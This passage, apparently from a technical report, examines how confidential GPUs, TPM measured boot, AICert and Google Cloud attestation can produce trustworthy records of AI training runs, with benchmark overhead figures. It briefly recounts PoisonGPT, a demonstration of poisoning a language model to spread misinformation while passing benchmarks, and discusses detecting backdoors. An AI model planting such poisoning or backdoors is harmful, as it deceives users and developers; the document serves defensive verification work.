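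A job on 1,024 GPUs would fill 14 racks and use 16 GPUs in a 15th. If each rack worked as a single protected environment, the membership list could have 15 entries instead of 128. The verifier would still need the list, because no single rack could show that the other 14 belonged to the same job.

It is not yet clear how a rack will prove that all its parts belong together. In the abstract of a June 2026 talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) describe the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one system. They mention that NVIDIA has a solution for confidential computing across several nodes but don't explain it in the abstract. They also name the problem of binding separate components into one system so that nobody can relay a report from elsewhere or substitute a part. The same problem arises with single GPUs.

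Vera Rubin also changes whom the verifier has to trust. Confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell requires an Intel or AMD processor, so a second company vouches for the CPU. NVIDIA makes the Vera CPU, so it would presumably vouch for both the CPUs and the GPUs.

NVIDIA says the platform's seven new chips are in full production, and Techedt names Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Neither statement shows that a customer can already run a training job in the rack-scale mode.

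Traffic between racks still travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA claims that its DOCA software can encrypt this traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Techedt. Before relying on this encryption, a verifier would have to know where the keys are. If a network card holds them, the node's quote has to cover evidence from that card, and the membership list has to include the card's key. The abstract of Nertney and Gilson's talk lists GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as parts of the attested system, but not network cards. Until NVIDIA documents how to attest the cards, encrypting inside the confidential VMs is safer for a training record.

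## What confidential mode costs in training speed

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic on a GPU, but it does slow copies between the CPU and the GPU, the commands that start each calculation, and the exchanges between GPUs. How much speed a training run loses depends on how often it does each of these.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by researchers at Confidential.ai, has the most direct measurements on recent hardware. The researchers ran the same jobs on one server with eight B200s, with confidential mode on and then off, changing only the GPU setting and the VM's TDX protection.

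### Copies between the CPU and the GPU

Every copy between the VM and a confidential GPU passes through a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. NVIDIA describes the driver and the GPU as sharing the work. To send a batch of training data:

1. The driver encrypts the data inside the VM with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also produces a tag for detecting changes.
2. It writes the encrypted data to the bounce buffer.
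3. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
4. The GPU decrypts the data, checks the tag and stores the result in its protected memory.

A copy from the GPU to the CPU reverses these steps.

The CPU's share of the encryption limits copy speed. One core of the test machine could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, and Confidential.ai measured large copies at about 10 GB per second. More threads do not help, because the driver runs each GPU's encrypted session on a single core. With 16 threads, the speed of copies to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second. Another comparison in the same paper lists only 3.5 GB per second with confidential mode on, against 51.6 with it off. The paper does not explain why the 3.5 figure is so far below 10.

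*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing in GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, 2025) reports a measured encryption speed of 3.36 GB per second and data transfers that took up to 19.7 times as long in confidential mode. Software accounts for some of the variation between systems. NVIDIA advises operators to use version 3.5.0 or later of the OpenSSL encryption library, which encrypts faster by using newer processor instructions.

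Slow copies have little effect on a language model's training speed because text takes up little space. A batch of 1,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens, at four bytes per token, is about 16 MB and takes less than 2 milliseconds to send at 10 GB per second. Saving a checkpoint moves more data but happens rarely. The weights of a 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 GB at two bytes each, so eight GPUs copying 10 GB apiece would need about a second. Saving the optimizer state as well could make this take several times as long. Training would slow down much more if the program kept its optimizer state in CPU memory to save space on the GPU, because it would have to make large copies at every step.

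### Launching work on the GPU

A GPU kernel is a small program that the CPU tells the GPU to run. One training step launches thousands of them. In confidential mode, each launch command travels over an encrypted channel to the GPU's control processor.

On a single B200, confidential mode raised the time to launch a GPU task from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. With eight GPUs in the VM, Confidential.ai measured about 31 microseconds per launch. Waiting for the GPU to finish a task took no longer than usual.

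A delay of 12 microseconds per launch matters little when each kernel runs for several milliseconds, and the CPU can often queue the next launch while the GPU is still busy. The delay matters more when kernels are short. If a step lasted 50 milliseconds and needed 1,000 launches, the total delay could reach 12 milliseconds, or almost a quarter of the step. In a 14-second step, the same delay would be less than 0.1% of the time.

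Developers can avoid most of this slowdown with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can submit them all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 kernel launches per step, confidential mode slowed the program by a factor of 2.41 without a graph and 1.04 with one. Tinfoil (2026) expects later NVIDIA drivers to include some of the workarounds that developers must now build into their own software.

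### Exchanges between GPUs

GPUs that train a model together spend part of each step combining results. The most common exchange is an all-reduce, which adds up values from all the GPUs and gives every GPU the total. Blackwell encrypts these exchanges on NVLink, and Confidential.ai measured the effect on four B200s:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write by the GPU's copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
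| Write by its processing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all exchange | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times |

The last column is calculated from the measured speeds. The paper reports a 10 percent loss for both the all-reduce and the all-to-all exchange, but that figure does not match the speeds printed beside it.

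Confidential mode adds a roughly constant amount of transfer time per byte, so larger batches do not remove this overhead. The training slowdown depends on the share of each step that the GPUs spend waiting for exchanges. Confidential mode also adds a delay to each message, which is a larger share of the total time for short messages than for large ones.

### Why matrix multiplication is nearly unaffected

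Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. By the time a multiplication starts, both matrices are in GPU memory and the GPU has decrypted them. The processing cores then run the same instructions on the same numbers as they would with confidential mode off.

An H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so reading from it requires no decryption. Confidential.ai says data on its Blackwell system stays encrypted in GPU memory. If so, the hardware encrypts and decrypts the data fast enough to avoid a measurable slowdown, since the company's tests showed no effect on matrix multiplication or memory speed. Confidential mode reserves 700 MB of memory on a B200, less than half a percent of the total.

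Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations. At 627 trillion operations per second, the rate per GPU in one of the training tests below, this takes less than 2 milliseconds. Fetching the two matrices from the CPU through the bounce buffer would take about 27 milliseconds. The multiplication runs without encryption overhead only because the data is already on the GPU.

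Yang and colleagues tested unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically when a program needs it. In the worst case, a kernel took 164,030 times as long in confidential mode.

### Distributed training on emulated Hopper GPUs

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far larger slowdowns in data-parallel training, where the GPUs combine their gradients at each step.

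NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported confidential training with encrypted links between Hopper GPUs, so the researchers, at the University of Southern California, emulated it by writing their own GPU kernels to encrypt and authenticate the gradients. They checked the emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode, paired with an Intel Xeon Gold 6548Y+. It came within 16 percent of the real running time for image classifiers and within an average of 1.3 percent for language models. Because the check used only one GPU, it did not cover the encrypted exchange of gradients between GPUs, which caused the largest slowdowns in the emulation.

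They trained six models:

- ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which classify images, with a batch size of 1,024
- BERT-Base and BERT-Large, which are language models for tasks such as classifying text, with a batch size of 128
- GPT2-Large and GPT2-XL, which generate text, with a batch size of 1

The table gives the time per step as a multiple of the time without encryption:

| GPUs | Lowest reported | Highest reported | Average |
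|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 (ResNet-50) | 16.78 (GPT2-Large) | Not given |
| 4 | 3.29 (ResNet-50) | 42.36 (GPT2-Large) | 8.68 |
| 8 | Not given | 81.8 (GPT2-XL) | 16 |

The cause is the number of separate encryption operations. In a ring all-reduce, each of *n* GPUs passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbour in *n* − 1 rounds to add them up, then in another *n* − 1 rounds to distribute the totals. In every round, each GPU encrypts and authenticates what it sends, and decrypts and checks what it receives. Lee and colleagues count each of these pairs as two operations, which gives:

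operations per step = 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

Here *k* is the number of all-reduces in a step. With four GPUs, ResNet-50's 5 all-reduces require 60 operations per step, and GPT2-XL's 142 require 1,704.

#### Batch size and bucket size

Lee and colleagues did not vary the batch size, but its effect can be calculated. The amount of gradient data depends on the size of the model, not the number of examples, so a larger batch gives the GPUs more computation for each exchange. If a step has 1 second of computation and encryption adds 10 seconds, the step takes 11 times as long as it would without encryption. With a batch eight times as large, computation takes 8 seconds and encryption still adds 10, so the slowdown falls to 2.25 times. GPT-2's batch size of 1, which the researchers chose because of limited GPU memory, is close to the worst case.

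They did vary the bucket size. PyTorch, the training library, collects gradients in a bucket and starts an all-reduce when the bucket is full. Small buckets are normally better because the GPUs can exchange one bucket while computing the next. With encryption, fewer and larger exchanges are better. These are the results for GPT2-XL on two GPUs, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

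| Bucket setting | Data per all-reduce | All-reduces | Cost of each, relative to default | Total cost, relative to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 36% |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 22% |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 10% |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 15% |

With the 400 MB setting, GPT2-XL took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four.

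These improvements may be overstated. Nine exchanges of 430 MB total only 3.9 GB, while the other rows of the table total 6 to 7 GB for the same model. The four-GPU results are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the new setting made training 7.31 times as fast, but that would reduce the original 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3.03-fold. The general finding that larger buckets help doesn't depend on these figures, since the 100 MB and 200 MB settings already removed most of the slowdown.

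### Training on eight Blackwell GPUs

Confidential.ai used NVIDIA's encryption hardware instead of an emulation. It trained two in-house models with Megatron-core, a library for training large models on many GPUs. One is a dense model with 41 billion parameters. The other, with about 43 billion, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model.

| Model and number format | Mode off | Mode on | Time per step, relative to normal |
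|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, bf16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 |
| 41B dense, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 |
| About 43B, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 |

Developers use FP8, which stores numbers in 8 bits rather than the 16 of bf16, to make multiplication faster. For this model, however, FP8 was slower than bf16 even with confidential mode off, and 14 percent slower with it on.

The dense model used tensor parallelism, which divides each layer's matrices among the GPUs and needs an all-reduce in every layer. The mixture-of-experts model spread its experts over the GPUs and used all-to-all exchanges to send tokens to the experts. Both methods need a lot of communication between GPUs, which makes them demanding tests of NVLink encryption.

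The paper attributes the whole loss to encrypted exchanges, but this doesn't fit the FP8 result. An 18 percent loss of bandwidth, the worst in the NVLink tests, would make a transfer take 22 percent longer. Even a step that consisted entirely of transfers would slow by only 22 percent, yet the FP8 step slowed by 24 percent and also included a lot of multiplication. The link may have been slower with eight GPUs than in the four-GPU tests. The delay on short messages and the slower kernel launches could also have contributed.

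Confidential.ai does not publish a breakdown of the training step that would settle this. Such a breakdown is hard to get because NVIDIA disables detailed kernel profiling in confidential mode to stop timings from leaking secrets.

The paper also omits the batch size and the number of repetitions for the training tests. Repetition matters because programs that ran earlier can leave a confidential GPU in a slow state. In one early test, this made a 2 percent loss look like 16 percent, and the researchers then rebooted the machine before every measurement. Confidential.ai presumably has a commercial interest in confidential computing, and nobody outside the company can repeat the tests on its in-house models. Still, the paper includes its less favourable results, with training losses well above the 1 to 3 percent that the abstract reports for inference.

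### Why the two studies differ so much

The main difference is how the traffic is encrypted. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell's hardware encrypts NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed. Lee and colleagues' software had to do the same work on the GPU's processing cores, which are much less suited to it. Part of the authentication is a chain of calculations, each dependent on the one before, so they had to split the chain into pieces to run it in parallel.

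Their software also had a high fixed overhead per operation. Going from two GPUs to eight multiplies the number of operations in a ring all-reduce by seven, but each GPU sends only 1.75 times as much data because the pieces get smaller. If the overhead depended on the amount of data, the extra GPUs would therefore slow training much less than they did. In the bucket test, nearly tripling the data per all-reduce raised its overhead by only 8 percent, which also points to a fixed overhead.

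Differences between the training jobs widened the gap. GPT-2 with a batch size of 1 does little computation between exchanges, while each step of Confidential.ai's dense model lasted about 14 seconds. Lee and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL on two GPUs with fully sharded data parallelism, which divides the weights among the GPUs. That job used only five exchanges per step, and their emulated encryption added just 21 percent to the training time.

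The Blackwell results are the better guide for planning a run on current hardware. The Hopper results are useful mainly as a warning against frequent small exchanges. Hopper customers couldn't use the setup that was tested, since NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list only a single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe for Hopper. NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Protected PCIe to improve performance, so training in that mode should avoid most of the losses that Lee and colleagues found, though neither study measured training speed in that mode.

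NVIDIA claims up to 98 percent of normal performance in confidential mode, while Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured throughput gaps of 11.5 to 21 percent in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Both figures are for serving a finished model, which is a different workload from training, so they can't predict how much confidential mode slows training.

### What a 13 percent longer step adds to a 30-day run

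Suppose a run takes 30 days with confidential mode off. If every step takes 13 percent longer, the run takes:

30 × 1.13 = 33.9 days

The extra 3.9 days are about 94 hours, or roughly 750 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. If the same percentage applied to a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the overhead would be about 96,000 GPU-hours. The overhead in the mixture-of-experts result would add 3.3 days instead of 3.9, and the overhead in the FP8 result would add 7.2.

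If the developer has to stop after 30 days, the run will have fewer steps instead. There is time for about 186,000 steps at 13.95 seconds per step, but only about 164,000 at 15.8 seconds, which is 12 percent fewer.

Measuring the training data and hashing the checkpoints would add to these figures, though the added share should be small for large models. The Blackwell tests also exclude the time to start and attest the confidential VM. In a month-long run, this startup time matters only if the run restarts often.

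### Training across several servers

No one appears to have published measurements of confidential training across several servers. Lee and colleagues tested no more than eight GPUs, and Confidential.ai explicitly excluded transfers between servers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a working network of confidential servers but gives no speeds. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "near-unencrypted performance" for a whole Vera Rubin rack but gives no training result to support this.

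The loss could well be larger than 13 percent, because gradients that leave a server have to go through the CPU in slow, encrypted copies. As a rough estimate, suppose many servers each hold a full copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and combine their gradients once per step. At two bytes per value, each of a server's eight GPUs handles about 10 GB of gradients. In a ring all-reduce over many servers, each GPU sends almost 20 GB and receives the same amount. At 10 GB per second, this takes about 2 seconds in each direction, or 4 seconds in total if a single core has to encrypt and decrypt in turn. Encrypting the network traffic between servers would add more time.

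Four seconds is more than a quarter of a 14-second step. Developers normally hide the delay from such transfers by computing at the same time, but NVIDIA notes that confidential mode can force a program to wait for copies that would otherwise run in the background. Larger batches would help, because the servers would exchange gradients less often for the same amount of training data.

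## AICert and the use of a TPM without confidential computing

A developer can avoid the slowdown of confidential mode by leaving it off and taking evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a chip, or a software emulation of one, that stores measurements taken during a machine's startup and signs them on request. It works alongside any GPU and does nothing during the training steps. However, the verifier usually has to trust whoever runs the machine.

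### How measured boot works

A computer starts in stages: the firmware loads a boot loader, which loads the kernel, which starts everything else. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next and sends the hash to the TPM before running it. The TPM keeps these measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software can only extend a PCR, by the same rule as TDX's runtime registers:

PCR<sub>new</sub> = H(PCR<sub>old</sub> ‖ *m*)

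A toy hash function could multiply the register's old value by 3, add the measurement, square the result and keep the remainder after division by 101. In this example, the register starts at 0, the boot loader's hash is 17 and the kernel's is 45.

1. The firmware measures the boot loader. (3 × 0 + 17)² = 289, which leaves 87.
2. The boot loader measures the kernel. (3 × 87 + 45)² = 93,636, which leaves 9.

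A verifier who knows the two expected hashes can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the register. If someone replaces the kernel with one whose hash is 46, the register ends at 16 instead of 9.

A malicious boot loader could report a false hash for the kernel, but the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's own hash. Suppose that hash is 18, which takes the register to 21. To hide, the boot loader must report a second measurement that brings the register back to 9. In the toy version it can report 41, since (3 × 21 + 41)² = 10,816 leaves a remainder of 9. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a measurement.

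No earlier stage measures the first piece of firmware, so the verifier has to assume that it is genuine.

To produce evidence, the TPM signs the PCR values with its attestation key. The signed result is called a quote, as Intel's is. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that trust in the attestation key depends on a second key in the TPM, the endorsement key.

### AICert's workflow

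Mithril Security, a startup in Paris, built AICert to extend measured boot to a training job. In an earlier demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company altered an open language model to spread misinformation while passing standard benchmarks, and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet presents AICert as the response to PoisonGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the project.

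AICert fine-tunes models with Axolotl, an open-source training tool. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and the project's code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), give the steps:

1. The developer builds an operating system image that contains the AICert server, Axolotl and a network proxy. A script records the image's expected measurements and uploads the image to Microsoft's Azure cloud.
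2. The command `aicert finetune` creates a VM from the image. The boot stages extend the lower registers.
3. The server hashes its own network certificate into PCR 15.
4. The developer's client fetches a quote, checks it against the expected measurements, and only then sends the training configuration.
5. The server downloads the base model and dataset and hashes the inputs into PCR 14.
6. Axolotl fine-tunes the model in a container that has no connection to the outside.
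7. The server hashes the outputs into PCR 8.
8. The server requests a quote over all the registers and returns it with the model.

Step 3 prevents an impostor from showing the client another machine's quote. Mithril Security's *Attested TLS* describes the same technique in a sister project, where the client checks that the certificate on its current connection is the one in the quote.

By the end of the run, the registers hold the following:

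| Register | Contents | How a verifier knows the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0–3 | Firmware | The image's measurement file |
| PCR 4 | Kernel, initial file system and boot stub | The image's measurement file |
| PCR 8 | Outputs, including the weights | By hashing the files |
| PCR 12 and 13 | Kernel command line and system extensions | Must be zero, because AICert allows neither |
| PCR 14 | Base model, dataset and other inputs | From published hashes of the inputs |
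| PCR 15 | Server's certificate | By hashing the certificate |

In the sample measurement file, PCRs 1, 2 and 3 have identical values. The firmware probably recorded only the standard marker for the end of the firmware stage in each, so a match there provides little information.

### The certificate and how to check it

AICert issues its certificate as a file named `attestation.json`, which Mithril Security calls an AI bill of materials, after the parts lists that manufacturers keep. The file identifies the base model, dataset, configuration and output, and includes the amount of computation used, as counted by the training library. According to Mithril Security, this count is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's peak speed by the training time, but it is only as reliable as the library.

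The verification command checks the quote's signature and compares the boot registers with known values. The correct values for PCRs 8, 14 and 15 cannot be known in advance, so the user has to check those by hand. The TPM extends a PCR by combining its old value with a file's hash, so the PCR never equals the hash itself. The user therefore needs the individual hashes in order and has to repeat the extensions.

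The sample configuration identifies its model and dataset versions by SHA-1 hashes. Researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so a dishonest developer who writes the dataset could in principle prepare two versions with the same hash. A new system should use SHA-256 throughout.

Any sufficiently privileged program in the VM could extend PCR 8 with the hash of an unrelated file, much as it could misuse a signing key stored in the VM. AICert's image blocks most network traffic, which makes this harder. According to Mithril Security, any change to the firewall rules would show up in PCR 4.

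The rules leave two Azure addresses open, one of which supplies settings that the customer chose when creating the VM. Since the customer is the prover, a reviewer should find out what the image does with those settings. The reviewer should also confirm that the image contains no agent that lets the customer run commands from Azure's control panel.

### Limits and current state of the project

AICert records only fine-tuning, which limits some of the uses that Mithril Security advertises, such as proving that a model was not trained on copyrighted data. The certificate identifies the base model by its version but contains nothing about the data used to train it. For example, a certificate for a fine-tuned copy of TinyLlama, the 1.1-billion-parameter model in the sample configuration, cannot show whether TinyLlama itself was trained on copyrighted data.

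Aguirre and Millet (2024) similarly say in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). Later in the article, they list the detection of poisoned models and datasets as unsolved. The second statement is the accurate one, because hashes identify data but don't show whether it is harmful.

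Aguirre and Millet also acknowledge that no third party had audited AICert and that its robustness was untested. The repository carries a warning not to run it in production.

AICert supported only Azure. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* lists Amazon's and Google's clouds as coming soon, and Aguirre and Millet planned to add Azure's confidential GPUs next. Neither seems to have happened. In June 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the last change to the code as 25 June 2024, a month before Aguirre and Millet's article. The repository had no tagged releases, and its owner had not archived it.

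Mithril Security's founder announced in early 2024 that the company would put its resources into software that automates web browsing. Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that H, another Paris company, bought Mithril Security in the second half of that year. AICert is best treated as an unmaintained proof of concept, useful for its design.

### Three kinds of TPM

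How much a TPM quote is worth depends on where the TPM is.

| Kind | Location | Machine it measures | Who the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | A chip on the motherboard | The physical server | The makers of the chip and firmware, and anyone with physical access |
| Emulated by the cloud provider | The provider's software, outside the VM | The VM | The provider |
| Emulated inside a confidential VM | The VM's protected memory | The VM | The processor's maker and the author of the TPM software |

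A discrete TPM keeps its keys in separate hardware, so an administrator cannot simply copy them. But the chip records whatever it receives over its connection to the rest of the board. Someone with access to that connection may be able to reset the chip without restarting the server, then send it the measurements of an approved boot while the server runs something else. A discrete TPM therefore provides only weak evidence when the prover owns the server.

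AICert uses a TPM that the cloud provider emulates. The provider's software holds the keys and the registers, so the provider could sign any values. Mithril Security accepts this and lists the cloud provider as trusted. Customers can do little to check whether that trust is justified. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the Trusted Computing Group, which publishes the TPM standard, notes that cloud operators control their vendors, supply chains and deployment, and that customers see little of these processes.

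With the third kind, which VerifiableFL's prototype uses, the processor's report authenticates the TPM's key, and the host cannot read that key through software. This kind is a form of confidential computing and shares its weaknesses, including vulnerability to the TEE.fail attack. An attacker who can forge the processor's report can make a false TPM appear genuine. Google also uses boot measurements to attest its confidential GPU machines.

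A quote looks much the same in all three cases, so a verifier should check the attestation key's certificate to find out which kind of TPM signed the quote.

### What a TPM leaves unprotected

The next table compares AICert, which uses a cloud provider's TPM and an ordinary GPU, with a setup that uses a confidential VM and a confidential GPU. The comparison assumes that both run the same software image and that nobody physically attacks the hardware.

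| Event | Provider's TPM, ordinary GPU | Confidential VM and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| The VM boots a different kernel or driver | Detected | Detected, if the image measures its boot |
| The developer later swaps the checkpoint file | Detected | Detected |
| The host reads the training data or weights | Possible | Blocked |
| The host changes memory during training | Possible and undetected | Blocked |
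| The host forges the whole report | Possible | Needs a key held in the processor |
| The GPU runs altered firmware | Not covered | Covered by the GPU's report |

The fourth row matters most for a training record. If the host overwrites some of the weights in memory halfway through the run, training continues from the altered weights, the server accurately hashes the result into PCR 8, and every check passes.

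AICert also hashes its inputs before Axolotl starts, so a dishonest host could swap the dataset on disk between hashing and training. PAL\*M's defence against this attack would not be enough, because without isolated memory the host could alter each record after it was hashed.

Measured boot covers the GPU driver in the VM's image but not the firmware running on the card. Aguirre and Millet write that TPMs can secure computing stacks "including GPUs", which is true of the software that controls the GPU. AICert's default machine has an NVIDIA A100, which predates confidential mode, and its workflow collects no report from the card.

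### When the weaker method is enough

Unlike confidential computing, AICert is designed for cases where the host is trusted and the developer is not. If a small company fine-tunes a model on Azure and a hospital wants to know what data went into it, Microsoft has no obvious motive to help the company lie. A TPM quote is then reasonable evidence, provided the image denies the company access to the machine. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, similarly has the build service produce the record rather than the developer.

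The argument fails when the developer and the host are the same company. A large AI developer that trains in its own data centre controls the emulated TPM or has physical access to the discrete one, so the TPM's quotes provide little evidence beyond the developer's own claims.

Availability is another reason to use a TPM. Aguirre and Millet note that most servers already have one, whereas NVIDIA supports confidential computing on the H100 only with certain AMD and Intel processors. In *Mithril Security Summer Update*, Millet writes that no NVIDIA GPU with a confidential mode was available when Mithril Security began adapting its software to GPUs. In *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, written after the H100 arrived, he still recommended an emulated TPM to customers who trust their cloud provider and need a wide choice of GPUs. For infrastructure they do not trust, he recommended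 the H100 with TDX or SEV-SNP.

The method should also slow training very little. Mithril Security claims that AICert does not slow it at all, but has not published measurements. The claim is plausible for the training steps, because the TPM is idle while they run and traffic to the GPU needs no extra encryption. Hashing before and after training still takes time. On a cluster, network cards could also keep reading GPU memory directly. That could make TPM evidence attractive for very large runs, although the nodes would still need a signed membership list.

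Many errors in a training record are accidental. One server out of 128 may boot last month's image with an older driver, or an engineer may start a run with the wrong version of a dataset. The old image shows up as an unexpected register value in the TPM quote, and the wrong dataset shows up in the input hashes. The quote and hashes also reveal tampering by an intruder who has replaced the boot loader, or by an employee who swaps a checkpoint after the run but has no control over the host.

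## What Google Cloud's confidential GPU machines attest

Google Cloud rents out a confidential VM with an H100 attached, so a developer can get stronger evidence than a provider's TPM offers without owning the hardware. The machine type, `a3-highgpu-1g`, runs Intel TDX. Wang and colleagues used one for their benchmark and list 26 virtual processors, 234 GB of memory and one H100 with 80 GB. Google made it generally available in July 2025, according to its release notes. PAL\*M's test machine had almost the same combination of processor and GPU.

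A customer can collect evidence about six layers of this machine:

| Layer | Supplier | Who signs the evidence | Who publishes the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and TDX module | Intel | Intel's quoting enclave, in the TDX quote | Intel |
| Virtual firmware | Google | The same quote | Google |
| Boot loader, kernel and boot settings | The image's publisher or the customer | The same quote | The customer has to calculate it |
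| GPU driver | NVIDIA, often through a Linux distribution | Nobody; Secure Boot only checks the driver's own signature | Nobody |
| GPU and its firmware | NVIDIA | The GPU | NVIDIA |
| Identity of the VM and its host | Google | The same quote, for the VM | Google |

These layers establish *E*, the environment in the full claim. They do not cover the container, the training script, its libraries, the dataset or the checkpoint.

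### Firmware and boot measurements

On this machine, MRTD covers only the virtual firmware, which Google builds and maintains. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how to check it. The customer takes the MRTD from the quote and downloads the file with that name from public storage. This file is a launch endorsement signed by Google. It lists the firmware's valid MRTD values, which vary with the VM's memory size, along with a security version number and the hash of the firmware binary. As with NVIDIA's RIMs, old firmware can pass unless the verifier sets a minimum version.

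The later boot stages extend TDX's runtime registers 0 to 2, and a log in the VM records each extension. A verifier replays the log, checks that the result matches the signed register values, and then reads the individual entries.

Register values change with every kernel update, which makes them awkward to check, so Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* suggests choosing stable values, such as PCR 0 in the VM's virtual TPM. That is poor advice for a training record, because PCR 0 would be the same for any kernel, driver or training script. The sample code on the same page calculates it from the firmware's version string, a number for the type of confidential computing, and a separator. The TDX registers reveal more, and using them also keeps Google's virtual TPM out of the trusted computing base.

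Google leaves register 3 free for the customer's own measurements, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. A training system could record its container and configuration there. Google's TDX event log covers only registers 0 to 2, so the system would have to keep its own log for register 3.

### The driver and the GPU

The customer installs the GPU driver, which the GPU's report does not cover. Google Cloud advises customers to turn on Secure Boot, which makes the VM load only drivers that the Linux distribution has signed.

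Secure Boot is optional, however, so an outside verifier should check the boot log to see whether it was on and not assume it. Wang and colleagues ran their benchmark with it off, and say they do not claim that their security configuration was complete. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM token claims* describes the Secure Boot field in Google's attestation tokens as always true, but the field decodes to false in that page's encoded sample token.

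Even when Secure Boot is on, it accepts any driver version with a valid signature. It does not check Python, the GPU libraries or the training script.

For the GPU itself, Google provides a tool that requests a report and checks it inside the VM. The tool can also save the evidence to a file, which a developer could give to an outside verifier.

This check sometimes fails on genuine machines. In September 2026, Google still listed a known issue in which measurement record 9 does not match its expected value, and said that it was working on a fix with NVIDIA. Until the issue is fixed, the customer has to stop the VM completely and start it again, because rebooting from inside the VM doesn't help. Google does not explain what record 9 measures, and a verifier that ignored it could miss a real change in whatever it covers. Restarting the VM and keeping a log of the failed attempts would be safer.

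### Evidence that the machine belongs to Google

The TDX quote can also help show where the VM is running. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two checks:

- Google puts a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the VM's identifier in a field of the quote called MR_OWNER. A verifier who knows those three values can recompute the hash.
- Google keeps a public registry of its TDX hosts. The verifier looks up the processor's identifier and finds the host's location and the date when Google last provisioned its certificates.

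The checks are useful together. The operator of any TDX host can set MR_OWNER, so a dishonest prover could copy Google's hash onto its own server, but that server's processor should not be in Google's registry. If the processor is in the registry, the machine is presumably in a Google data centre, where the developer cannot attach probes to it. The verifier still has to trust Google's registry, and the checks offer little protection if Google is the developer.

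Google's worked example uses a machine without a GPU, so a customer should confirm that the A3 hosts are in the registry too.

### CENSUS's test of CPU and GPU attestation

CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested an early version of the A3 machine. The company's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) examines whether hardware attestation works consistently across the processor and the GPU, and what prevents a customer from trusting the whole system.

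CENSUS began with the processor. It built an Ubuntu image that combined the kernel, the initial file system and the boot settings in a single file, then compared the expected measurements with those in the quote. Runtime register 1 matched. Google's tool also reproduced MRTD. CENSUS did not calculate runtime register 0 in advance, because events during startup make its value harder to predict.

CENSUS also tried to rebuild Intel's software from source. Its build of the quoting enclave had the same measurement as Intel's signed version, so an outsider can confirm which code signs the quotes. It found no equivalent method for the TDX module, so a verifier had to trust Intel for that module's measurement.

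The harder problem was connecting the CPU evidence to the GPU evidence. Intel Trust Authority's combined attestation did not work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems. CENSUS therefore wrote a server to run in the VM and a client to check it:

1. The client sends a nonce. The server generates a key pair and a network certificate.
2. The server requests a TDX quote whose report data covers the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
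3. The client checks the quote, the measurements, the nonce and the certificate's hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
5. The server checks that the GPU is in confidential mode and ready for work. It then attests the GPU with a new nonce and returns NVIDIA's token.
6. The client checks the token and uploads its workload over the same connection.

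The method shows that the GPU token came from the server that holds the certified key. The client still relies on the server's measured code to query the GPU attached to the server's own VM.

This sequence suits a customer who wants to protect a secret workload. For a training record, step 6 comes too late. The workload arrives after both reports, so neither one identifies it. The server would need to hash the workload on arrival and request another quote.

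The GPU's report leaves out the driver, so CENSUS recommends two Linux features that would supply evidence about it from the processor's side. IMA records hashes of files as the system uses them, and dm-verity checks every block of a read-only disk against a known hash.

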